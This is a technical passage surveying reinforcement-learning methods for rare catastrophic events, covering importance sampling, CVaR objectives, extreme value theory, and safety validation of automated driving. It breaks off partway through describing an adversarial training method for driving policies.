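Weights are unnecessary when the agent can see the rare situation before it acts. Suppose it snows on one day in 1,000. Training a robot in snow half the time doesn't bias its choice of route on a snowy day, because the value of each route in snow doesn't depend on how often it snows. But the robot can't see a hidden brake fault when it chooses a route, so its choice should reflect the fault's true probability. Any decision it makes before the snow starts should likewise reflect the true probability of snow.

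### Adjusting the failure rate during learning

In 2008, Frank and colleagues built this correction into a learning algorithm called REASA. It divides the possible transitions from each state into normal and rare ones:

$$p(s'\mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon(s))\,f(s'\mid s,a) + \varepsilon(s)\,g(s'\mid s)$$

Here ε is the true probability of a rare event, f gives the next state in normal operation, and g gives the next state after a rare event. The simulator uses an adjustable rate ε̂ in place of ε. REASA starts with ε̂ = 1/2 and repeats these steps:

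1. Choose an action, trigger a rare event with probability ε̂, and observe the reward r and next state s′.
2. Set the weight w to ε/ε̂ if the rare event happened, or to (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it didn't.
3. Move the state's estimated value V(s) toward w(r + γV(s′)).
4. Update one of two running averages. T tracks the rare events' contribution to the state's value, ε(r + γV(s′)). U tracks the normal transitions' contribution, (1 − ε)(r + γV(s′)).
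5. Set ε̂ to |T|/(|T| + |U|), but keep it slightly away from 0 and 1 so that both kinds of transition continue to appear.

For the shortcut with a penalty of 100, T is −0.1 and U is 0.999, so REASA would simulate a collision on about 9% of trips. With a penalty of 10,000, it would do so on about 91%, as utility-weighted sampling does. With the smaller penalty, adjusting the rate to 9% lowers the standard deviation of a single trip's weighted return to 0.63, compared with 1.10 at a 50% rate and 3.19 without oversampling.

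Frank and colleagues tested REASA on random problems with a rare event of probability 0.001. REASA's estimates were more accurate than those of an ordinary learning algorithm given 2,300 times as many transitions. They were nearly as accurate as those of an older method that has to know and control every transition probability.

A larger test estimated the value of a simple plan for linking ten cities by cable. Each link fails about once every four years, and losing any link cuts off part of the network. REASA sampled failures more often, about once every 54 days per link, and its estimate settled quickly. The ordinary estimate varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

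REASA needs the true value of ε. If the engineer enters 0.01 instead of 0.001, the shortcut with a penalty of 100 gets an estimated value of −0.01.

REASA also assumes that rare events don't depend on the agent's action, but most accidents do. Suppose an engineer fits the model to logs in which the robot took each route half the time. The model then estimates a collision rate of 0.0005 for both routes. The original penalty lowers each route's expected return by about 5, so the shortcut still looks better by about 1, and it would however large the penalty was. Giving each action its own collision rate fixes this.

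### Learning the proposal along with the policy

REASA evaluates a fixed policy and requires someone to specify which events matter. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes both restrictions. It needs a simulator with adjustable conditions, such as wind or friction, and makes two updates after each run. The first uses the run's importance weight to improve the policy. The second changes the proposal distribution to reduce the variance of the policy updates, which shifts the simulator toward the conditions that matter most for the current policy.

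One test of OFFER used a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In 1% of runs, the landscape shifts and all penalties are 1,000 times as large. OFFER learned to simulate this rare event in about 80% of runs when the agent could observe it and about 90% when it couldn't. Ordinary policy training improved only on normal runs, so its overall score barely changed.

OFFER learned more slowly than ordinary training on normal runs when the agent could see the rare event, but soon caught up when the agent couldn't, because the agent used the same features in both situations. In a harder version, where the rare event needed two triggers at once, OFFER learned to make both more likely. It also taught a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was only occasionally nearby, which ordinary training failed to do.

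OFFER has nothing to learn from until the simulator produces the rare event. A 1-in-100 event soon turns up by chance, but a one-in-a-million event may not, so an engineer might first use the cross-entropy method or adaptive stress testing to find an example.

### Reweighting scenarios inside a planner

A planner can oversample dangers within a single decision. IS-DESPOT, which Luo, Bai and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, describe, is a version of the DESPOT planner that draws its scenarios from a proposal distribution. It multiplies each reward by the scenario's importance weight up to that step. If b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, and v is the return from there, the best proposal for a given policy is

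$$q(s) \propto b(s)\sqrt{E[v\mid s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v\mid s)}$$

The variance matters because the planner estimates the return from each state by simulation. In most of their experiments, Luo and colleagues learned the two quantities beforehand from 50,000 simulated runs.

In one test, an agent can open either of two doors. A tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01, and opening that door when the tiger is there brings a penalty of 10,000. Opening a door without a tiger brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which has a penalty of 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. The learned proposal put the tiger behind the right-hand door in 60% of scenarios. IS-DESPOT was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT did worse even with 500.

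The table gives average returns, which are comparable only within a row. The last column divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of scenarios, which adds a little bias but usually makes the estimate steadier.

| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
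| Clearing landmines | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Collecting rocks | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pac-Man with hidden ghosts | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

The rock-collecting task has no rare disasters, so there was little to gain from sampling failures more often. In the Pac-Man game, a hand-designed proposal distribution made ghosts chase the player more often at every distance. The planner using it scored 317, no better than DESPOT.

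Luo and colleagues also used IS-DESPOT to drive a small vehicle among pedestrians. They made three events more common in the planner's scenarios: pedestrians suddenly changing direction, pedestrians walking into the vehicle, and repeated failures to slow down. When a pedestrian acted out a sudden turn, the vehicle using DESPOT had already sped up and had to make an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle had kept a steady speed and slowed down in time. In simulation, IS-DESPOT's collision rate was about a quarter of DESPOT's, with similar travel times. Both rates were below 1 in 1,000 over 15,000 trials per planner, so the comparison is based on a small number of collisions.

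*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea in a planner that takes 14 milliseconds per decision. After a tree search chooses a series of actions, the planner refines the car's path using 64 scenarios. In these scenarios, road users who might cross the car's path behave dangerously more often than predicted, and normalized weights correct for the oversampling. On ordinary scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, the planner scored 99.36 out of 100 for safety, compared with 98.74 for an earlier planner. On hard scenes, the scores were 96.76 and 96.32.

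Importance sampling may not explain these gains, because the new planner also builds its search tree about 155 times as fast, and Jin and colleagues report no test of the planner without importance sampling. Its tree search assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action, which causes the same kind of overoptimism as hindsight optimization. Importance weights don't correct this overoptimism.

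### Forgetting a catastrophe after learning to avoid it

An agent that learns to avoid collisions stops producing examples of them. Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience, where new trips eventually replace the old collisions. The neural network can then forget to avoid collisions, and the policy may drift back toward the shortcut. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) reports that DQN agents did this repeatedly, even on toy problems. Larger penalties don't help once the collisions have left the buffer. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because collisions make up an ever smaller share of the buffer.

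**Intrinsic fear.** Lipton and colleagues keep the states that led up to each catastrophe in a separate buffer. They train a second network, the fear model F, on equal numbers of these danger states and safe states. The agent subtracts a penalty λF(s′) from the value it learns for any action that leads to state s′. The method prevented repeated catastrophes on their toy problems. On the Atari game Asteroids, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, it raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost.

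Training on equal numbers of safe and danger states is itself unweighted oversampling. If the shortcut looks the same on safe trips as on trips that end in a collision, the fear model gives it a score of 0.5, although the true risk is 0.001. With a collision penalty of 100, any λ above about 1.8 would then make the robot refuse a shortcut that it should take. An engineer can correct the score if the true share p of danger states is known:

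$$\text{true odds} = \frac{F}{1-F}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Lipton and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε, where ε is how often the best policy enters a danger state. This bound is reassuring if the best driving policy never comes close to danger, but if that policy takes a slightly risky shortcut on every trip, ε can be large and the bound too loose to be useful.

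In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and Sahin (2025) gave an agent a learned fear response. They found that changing the threshold at which the fear activates produced a range of avoidance behavior, which they compare to anxiety disorders.

**Prioritized replay**, which Schaul and colleagues published in 2016, draws a stored transition more often when the agent's prediction for it was further off. Suppose the buffer contains collisions at their true rate and the program draws each trip in proportion to its error. With a collision penalty of 100, the shortcut's value would settle at about −2.1 without importance weights, and the robot would avoid the shortcut. With the weights, the value settles at 0.899. The usual version phases in the weights during training, so surprising outcomes have too much influence on early estimates. The method also can't draw a collision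 that has left the buffer.

**Restarts from near-failure states.** The simulator can save its state just before a collision and start many training runs from there, much as KataGo's developer started some games from positions containing rings. Events after the restart happen at their true probabilities, so they need no weights, but the saved state can contain a cause of the collision that the robot can't see. If a child was already running behind a parked van, the child will be there in every restart, and the robot may learn that all parked vans are dangerous. Starting a little earlier and resampling whatever the robot can't see avoids this.

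### New failures in place of old ones

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, extend dense learning, a method from automated driving, to other robots. Their criticality world model doesn't predict future states. It only scores how likely the current policy is to fail in a given situation. The method has four steps:

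1. Run the policy and train the model on which runs failed.
2. Collect new training scenarios, favoring those with high risk scores but giving every scenario some chance.
3. Resample the collected scenarios according to their importance weights, and train a copy of the policy, called the specialist, on them.
4. Let the specialist act when the risk score is above a threshold, and the original policy otherwise.

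The table compares failure rates with those from extra training on randomly chosen scenarios, using the same kind of switch between policies.

| Task | Original policy | Random scenarios | Risky scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on uneven ground | 0.036% | 0.034% | 0.015% |
| Simulated arm pushed by outside forces | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| Simulated arm, LIBERO benchmark | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
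| Simulated two-armed robot | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% |
| Real arm putting a banana on a plate | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% |

The first two rows overstate the method's advantage because training on risky scenarios continued for more rounds. After 12 rounds of training in each case, the arm pushed by outside forces failed 2.34% of the time with risky scenarios and 3.36% with random ones. The difference on LIBERO could be due to chance. The experiments also don't separate the benefit of choosing risky scenarios from the benefit of correcting for that choice.

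Fixing failures also created new ones. In about 120,000 matched runs chosen to favor risky terrain, 681 of the four-legged robot's failures became successes and 335 of its successes became failures. For the two-armed robot, the specialist fixed 19 failures and introduced 8, while a policy trained on random scenarios fixed 16 and introduced 13 on the same runs.

Without the original policy to fall back on, the specialists for LIBERO and the two-armed robot failed more often than the policies they started from. Resampling can restore the frequency of ordinary scenarios already in the training set, but it can't add ones the engineer never collected.

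He and colleagues show this trade-off in a simple classification task, using two training sets with the same number of ordinary and exceptional examples. A network trained on one kind of exception and ten kinds of ordinary case was right on 92% of ordinary cases but only 45% of the other nine kinds of exception. With ten kinds of exception and one kind of ordinary case, the figures were 71% and 77%. An auditor should therefore rerun the scenarios that the old policy handled well and count new failures separately from fixed ones.

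### Invented failures

Oversampling also magnifies errors in the simulator. Suppose a bug makes the robot fall through the road on one slow-route trip in 100,000, with a penalty of 100. With weights, the bug lowers the slow route's value by only 0.001. If the engineer raises the bug's frequency to 50% without weights, the slow route appears to have a value of −50, and a robot that has also learned to avoid the shortcut will stay in the depot.

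Weights protect less when the simulator greatly overestimates how often an invented failure happens. A search for failures can also fill the training data with useless ones, as happened with PROWL's camera-swinging. Before training on new kinds of failure, an engineer should reproduce a few of them in a more accurate simulator or on a test track.

### Weights that vary too much

Long runs make the weights uneven in training, just as they do in failure-rate estimates. Suppose the simulator gives the robot a 50% chance of a collision at each of ten steps, instead of the true 0.1%. Only one run in 1,024 avoids a collision, and that run has a weight of 1.998^10, or about 1,000. Almost everything the robot learns about safe driving then comes from these rare runs. The error bound that Luo and colleagues prove for IS-DESPOT also grows with the largest possible weight.

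Milder oversampling helps, and in the experiments with outside forces, He and colleagues returned to ordinary sampling for the rest of a run once that run's weight fell below 0.01. Weighting can still leave little usable evidence. The 50 test trials with the real arm had an effective sample size of only 12.4, and the 95% interval for the 3.72% failure rate ran from 1.3% to 6.6%.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) presents Advis, a method that reweights ordinary runs rather than sampling failures more often. The weights are used to estimate how the agent would perform if an attacker slightly altered its observations. Advis gives more weight to bad actions that an attacker could make more likely, and trains the policy to do well under those weights. This takes no extra runs, but it can't reveal a collision that is missing from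 the ordinary ones.

To control the weights, Andam and colleagues increase the strength of the attack gradually, normalize the weights and apply them to short stretches of each run. They also cap the weights in one version of the estimate, but a cap can bring back bias. In the ten-step example, a cap of 100 would remove about nine-tenths of the credit for safe runs and make the robot too cautious.

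Advis had the best worst-case return of six methods on all three simulated robots, but without an attack its return was sometimes much lower than the best method's. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its return under the strongest attack was 1,569, compared with 1,129 for the next best method. Without an attack, its return was 2,600, the lowest of the six, while the highest was 3,555.

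## Optimizing for the worst outcomes instead of the average

Oversampling failures helps an agent estimate its average return. An engineer can also change the goal, so that the agent maximizes its average return within the worst cases only. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average outcome within the worst given fraction α of cases. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, define it for a return R as

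$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_y\left\{y-\frac{1}{\alpha}E[\max(y-R,\,0)]\right\}$$

The best y is a return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. For the shortcut, the worst 1% of trips are the 0.1% that end in a collision plus another 0.9% that are safe, so the CVaR is

(−10,000 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.009) / 0.01 = −999.1

The worst 0.1% of trips are all collisions, so the CVaR at that level is −10,000. It would still be −10,000 if collisions happened on 1 trip in 10, so the chosen fraction should be well above the failure rate. The slow route has a CVaR of 0 at every level, and a robot with the true probabilities would take it whether it optimized the average or the CVaR.

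A common shorthand for CVaR is the average of all returns at or below the cutoff. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) warn in *Distributional Deep Hedging* that this can be wrong when many outcomes share the same return. For the trips, the 1% cutoff is a return of 1, so the shorthand includes every trip and gives −9.001, the ordinary average.

### The whole trip or each step

An agent can apply CVaR once to the return of the whole run, or separately at every step, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose again that the brakes fail on 1 trip in 50, and that someone then steps out on 1 in 20 of those trips. With α at 10%, the CVaR of the whole trip is about −99. Applying CVaR at both steps gives about −999, because each application multiplies the weight on the bad outcome by ten.

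The per-step result therefore depends on how often the agent makes decisions. Cherrat and colleagues show that when a return is the sum of many small independent errors, the per-step risk grows with the square root of the number of steps, even if the total variance stays the same, so splitting a trip into 100 steps can make it look about ten times as risky.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the whole-run version as easier to interpret and the per-step version as consistent over time, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan halfway. The whole-run version also requires the agent to track what it has earned so far, since that affects whether a further loss would put the run among the worst 1%. Deng and colleagues note that the whole-run version may let an agent enter a dangerous state if the risk to the total return remains acceptable, while the per-step version is more cautious.

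Being cautious at each step doesn't always improve the whole episode. *Depth or Description?* (2026) tested planners that choose what information to request, and found that per-step CVaR improved the worst episodes only at the stricter risk setting. With two-step lookahead, it raised whole-episode CVaR by 0.040 but lowered the mean by 0.037.

### A tail objective can't find a missing collision

With 100 rollouts, the worst 1% is a single rollout. The chance that the batch contains no collision is still 90.5%, and in that case the estimated CVaR is 1 and the robot takes the shortcut. If the batch contains a collision, the estimate is −10,000 and the robot takes the slow route. A robot that averages the same 100 rollouts makes the same choice in every case, so changing the objective doesn't change the robot's behavior.

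CVaR protects against underestimating a probability. Deng and colleagues explain that CVaR equals the average return under the most harmful change to the probabilities that multiplies none of them by more than 1/α. When α is 1%, a collision can count up to 100 times as much as its estimated probability implies. But multiplying an estimate of zero still gives zero, so CVaR gives no weight to an outcome whose estimated probability is zero.

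The most cautious objective depends only on the worst possible outcome. Deng and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective still needs on the order of 1/p samples of each action in each state, where p is the smallest probability of any possible next state. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly finds that a highly risk-averse agent needs many runs to explore critical states that are hard to reach.

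Estimating CVaR usually takes more data than estimating the average, even when the sample includes disasters, because only the worst fraction α of the returns count. Estimating CVaR at 1% to a given precision can take about 100 times as many samples. CVaR also magnifies modeling errors. A model that underestimates the collision probability by 0.0001 overstates the shortcut's average return by about 1 and its CVaR at 1% by about 100.

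Training with a tail objective can make the original mistake worse. The standard method samples a batch of runs, keeps only the worst fraction α, and makes the actions in those runs less likely. Suppose the slow route's returns vary slightly around 0. If a batch has no collisions, the worst runs all took the slow route, so the update pushes the robot toward the shortcut.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem called "blindness to success". In the paper's maze, a short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard is present in 20% of runs. When present, the guard deducts an average of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The short path has a better average return than a longer one but a worse CVaR. Standard CVaR training never learned the longer path, because it learned only from the worst 5% of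 runs, and successful runs along that path weren't among them.

The remedy starts by optimizing the average and gradually narrows the objective to the worst outcomes. It also makes dangerous conditions more common in training, which requires some control over those conditions, and corrects for the change with importance weights. With this method, the agent learned the longer path. On three tasks, the method achieved a better CVaR and a better mean than standard CVaR training.

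*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but caps high returns. As Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, the ideal cap is the cutoff return of the best policy, which for the robot is 0. With that cap, the two routes look equal in a batch without collisions. This is better than favoring the shortcut, but it still doesn't show that the shortcut is dangerous.

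### Tree search that remembers bad outcomes

In October 2026, Trinh and colleagues presented two planners that store a distribution of returns for each action at each node and use it to calculate CVaR. CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) counts the returns nearest to each point on a grid. PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism) stores the returns themselves with their counts and merges the two closest values when its storage is full.

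To choose an action, both planners draw a random distribution that is plausible given the counts, calculate its CVaR and add a bonus for actions they have rarely tried. With n(s) visits to the state and n(s,a) tries of the action, they pick the action with the highest

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{sampled distribution}) + C\,\frac{n(s)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The planners pass a single number up the tree from each state, the average of its actions' CVaRs weighted by visits, so they optimize per-step CVaR. Trinh and colleagues prove that the expected error in the value at the top of the tree is at most C′/√n after n rollouts, so quadrupling the rollouts halves the bound. The proof assumes a tree of limited depth, bounded rewards, finitely many next states and a single best action at each node. CATSO's grid adds an error proportional to its spacing divided by α. C′ depends on the problem,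 so the bound doesn't guarantee that a small number of rollouts will reveal a rare collision.

The table shows the average number of catastrophes in 200 test runs of each planner's recommended choice, after 10,000 to 100,000 planning simulations.

| Task | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Shortcut beside a cliff | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
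| Repeated betting | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

The new planners usually did much better, although CATSO was no safer than UCT on the road network. But the catastrophes in these experiments are common enough that every planner had plenty of chances to sample them. The treasure fails 60% of the time, a highway has a 40% chance of its highest cost, and the wind has a 2% chance of pushing the agent off the cliff in each windy cell. The experiments show that storing distributions helps a planner respond to dangers it has seen, but they don't test whether it helps a planner find a 1-in-1,000 collision.

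CATSO can underestimate the risk of a collision before one occurs and overestimate it afterward. In the experiments, its grid initially covered returns from 0 to 0.01 and stretched only when a return fell outside it, so an unseen collision would get no probability. Each grid point also starts with an imaginary count of 1. After one collision in 1,000 visits, a grid of about 100 points would stretch down to −10,000, spreading the imaginary counts across that range. The shortcut's CVaR at 5%, calculated from the stored counts, would then be about −7,400, when the true figure is −199. PATSO has no imaginary counts and would give −199.

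### Extrapolating beyond the observed losses

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses larger than any in the sample. The peaks-over-threshold method picks a high threshold u and fits a curve, called the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed it:

$$P(L-u>y\mid L>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here L is the loss, σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets how slowly the tail dies away. If s is the probability of exceeding u divided by α, the average of the worst fraction α of losses is

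$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right]$$

Suppose 5% of a robot's deliveries are more than 10 minutes late, and the fitted parameters are σ = 4 and ξ = 0.2. The formula then puts the average delay in the worst 0.1% of deliveries at about 45 minutes, even if the log contains very few delays that long. This estimate is sensitive to the fit, since raising ξ to 0.3 increases it to 58 minutes.

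In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) used this method to train neural networks for hedging, which means trading a stock to offset the risk of an option the trader has sold. The networks were trained to minimize the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. One network estimated this average from the fitted curve, and the other used only the observed worst losses. When no threshold passed a test of fit, the first network also used the observed losses.

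| Loss after hedging | Observed losses | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary markets, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary markets, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme markets, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme markets, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme markets, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two performed almost identically across 100,000 ordinary market simulations. The fitted curve did much better in 3,000 simulations chosen because the option's payout was in its top 0.1%, and this advantage held with 50,000 to 400,000 training simulations. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the improvement in these markets doesn't reduce overall risk by the same amount. Such markets make up only 0.1% of the total, so reducing their mean loss by 7.46 lowers the overall mean by less than 0.01.

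The extrapolation is justified only if the extreme losses come from the same process as the losses used to fit the curve. In the hedging study, the extreme payouts came mostly from sudden price jumps, which occurred in about 1 simulation in 40, so the training data contained plenty of smaller examples. A robot's collisions come from a different process than its delays. If its log contains only delays, the fitted curve might put the worst 0.1% of losses at 45 when the true figure is 10,000. A test of fit won't reveal the error, because it can check only the losses in the log.

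A better measurement sometimes helps. If collisions happen when the robot passes slightly too close to people, an engineer could estimate how likely they are by extrapolating from the smallest gaps recorded on safe trips. That won't work for collisions caused by brake failure if the brakes worked on every recorded trip.

### When the rare outcome is a success

An agent can neglect rare successes in the same way, and a tail objective can help by focusing on the best outcomes. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called TailRL for rewards between 0 and 1. Averaging the reward is the same as averaging the probability of beating each possible threshold τ. TailRL averages the logarithms of those probabilities instead:

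$$J=\int_0^1 \log P(r>\tau)\,d\tau$$

The slope of log P is 1/P, so a reward level that the agent reaches once in 1,000 attempts gets 1,000 times the weight it would in an ordinary average. At each reward threshold, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the attempts that beat the threshold. If 15 attempts earn 0.2 and one earns 1, the best attempt gets 65 times as much credit as each of the others, compared with 5 times under ordinary averaging.

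Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, another method that scores attempts relative to their group:

- **Mazes.** TailRL learned from starting policies that found the shortest path in as few as 0.01% of attempts, where GRPO and RLOO failed to improve reliably.
- **Clicking the right item on a screen.** TailRL with 4 or 8 attempts matched RLOO's success rate with 1,024, a saving of 128 to 256 times.
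- **Speeding up programs.** The best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original program with TailRL, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO, which had learned to copy the original.

TailRL can't reinforce a success that never appears. In the maze tasks, the model earned partial credit for getting closer to the goal, so it could learn from attempts that didn't reach it.

TailRL also tolerates more failures. On the programming task, a single TailRL attempt was less likely to be correct than one from the other methods. That hardly matters when someone can test 1,024 programs and keep the fastest, but a robot can't undo a collision. If an engineer rescaled the rewards in the shortcut example to between 0 and 1, the best policy under TailRL would take the shortcut on about one trip in ten, because only the shortcut can earn the top reward.

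### When to keep maximizing the average

The average is usually the better objective when the rewards already reflect how bad each outcome is and the agent will face the decision many times. With a collision penalty of 100, the shortcut averages 0.899 per trip, but its CVaR at 1% is −9.1. A robot maximizing CVaR would refuse the shortcut at any α below about 10%, giving up a total reward of about 899 over 1,000 trips. In the treasure task, a more extreme case, trying for the treasure yields a reward of 500 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 otherwise. This averages 194, but CATSO and PATSO chose a guaranteed 2.

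CVaR makes more sense when the agent can't recover from a single bad run, or when an engineer suspects that the estimated probabilities of known dangers are too low. Either objective works much better with good tail sampling. If the simulator raises the collision probability to 0.5 and weights the results to compensate, 100 rollouts can estimate the shortcut's CVaR at 1% with a standard error of about 10%.

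## A worked case: rare situations in automated driving

Automated driving raises most of these problems, and its failures are unusually public. The shortcut example involved one kind of collision with a known probability. A robotaxi may meet many kinds of rare situations, such as a mattress on the freeway, a flooded underpass or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and nobody knows exactly how often each happens. Engineers call these situations the long tail because each is rare, but there are so many kinds that meeting one of them is not.

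### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng trace the difficulty to what they call the "curse of rarity". The moments that matter for safety are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They distinguish this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten levels each give 10 billion combinations.

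Methods that can handle many variables tend to struggle with rare events, and vice versa. Deep learning works with many variables but needs a frequent learning signal. Importance sampling is suited to rare events, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most driving tests based on it covered only short scenes with a few other road users.

To see how rarity weakens the learning signal, let X be what one moment of driving contributes to a policy update, and let ρ be the share of moments that are critical to safety. Suppose the ordinary moments push the policy in random directions that cancel out on average. They carry no signal, but they still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that a program that counts them as zero gets the same update on average. If ordinary and critical moments also produce updates of similar size, then

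$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all moments}) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical moments only})$$

If one moment in a million is critical, ignoring the rest cuts the variance at least a millionfold. Under the same assumption, the signal can't match the noise until the program has seen about a trillion moments (1/ρ²) if it uses all of them, or about a million (1/ρ) if it ignores the ordinary ones. The √p limit for the shortcut applied to the second, easier case, because trips without a collision contributed nothing to it.

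Someone still has to decide which moments are critical. Liu and Feng warn that the program needs near misses as well as crashes, because crashes alone give it no examples of what worked. Much of the drive before a crash may also be uninformative. Ordinary moments cancel out only if the car already handles ordinary traffic well, so this filter suits a late stage of training.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

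In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the cars would need

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers.

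A good car could easily fail this test. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take around 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has come much closer to these distances than seemed likely in 2016. By the company's own figures, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver through December 2025, with 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). By September 2026, Waymo was reporting a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

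These records give much stronger evidence about serious injuries than about deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles. They would have about 34 in 170.7 million miles, and a 92% reduction would leave about three. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's rate would almost certainly be at least three-quarters lower than theirs. At the benchmark rate for deaths, though, human drivers would average only 1.9 over the same distance and have a 16% chance of none, so even a record of no deaths would have been weak evidence that Waymo's death rate was lower.

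Waymo's fleet has kept growing, so its total may since have passed 275 million miles. That alone wouldn't settle the matter, because the calculation assumes that the software stays the same, and Waymo updates it often. The benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison comes mainly from surface streets. Fox News reported that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

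A car can also have a low average crash rate and still be very dangerous in rare situations. Suppose a car is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver in a situation that makes up one mile in 10,000. If its crash rate is otherwise 8% of the human rate, this weakness raises its overall crash rate to only 9% of the human rate.

### Making test traffic more dangerous

Feng and colleagues put the idea of learning only from critical moments into practice in 2023. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the states that aren't critical to safety from each simulated drive and joins the rest into a shorter series of dangerous moments.

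"Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" (Feng et al., 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train the vehicles around the car being tested, rather than the car itself. These vehicles learned when to cut in or brake to expose the car's weaknesses, and importance weights corrected the crash rate for this more dangerous traffic. In tests with a real car on a track and simulated traffic around it, this sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

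If the same reduction applied to deaths, 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000. That assumption is very uncertain, because the tests measured crashes, not deaths, and the correction is only as accurate as its model of how often real drivers behave dangerously.

### Mining rare scenes from ordinary driving

Engineers can also search existing recordings for rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset this way. Hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images first sorted the recordings into 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and debris or animals on the road. In one batch of 6,391,012 miles, this search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original driving.

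That is about one mile in 3,000, rare enough that a training set will consist mostly of ordinary scenes, but far more common than deaths, which occur once per 92 million miles. Most of the recordings found by mining will show a driver handling unusual circumstances without harm.

The dataset contains 4,021 clips, with 1,505 reserved for testing. Because an odd situation often has more than one good response, Xu and colleagues had experts score three possible paths for the car on a scale of 0 to 10. They grade a driving model by how closely its planned path matches the ones the experts liked. This is fairer than requiring the exact path the recorded driver took. But the model never drives in this test, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next.

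Training on mined scenes oversamples them without using weights to correct for this. The car could become too cautious if, for example, the clips overrepresent scenes where a pedestrian at the curb suddenly steps out, since most pedestrians at the curb don't.

### Training against an opponent that keeps adapting

A fixed set of scenes also gets less useful as the car learns to handle it. *ADV-0* addresses this by training an attacker alongside the driver, as *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) explains. The attacker controls another vehicle in a scene taken from real traffic, and each round has four steps:

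1. The attacker proposes several paths for its vehicle.
2. The program estimates the driver's return against each path, using the driver's recent paths in the same scene to avoid running the simulator again.
3. It picks one of the attacker's paths at random, favoring those that leave the driver with a low return, and trains the driver against it.
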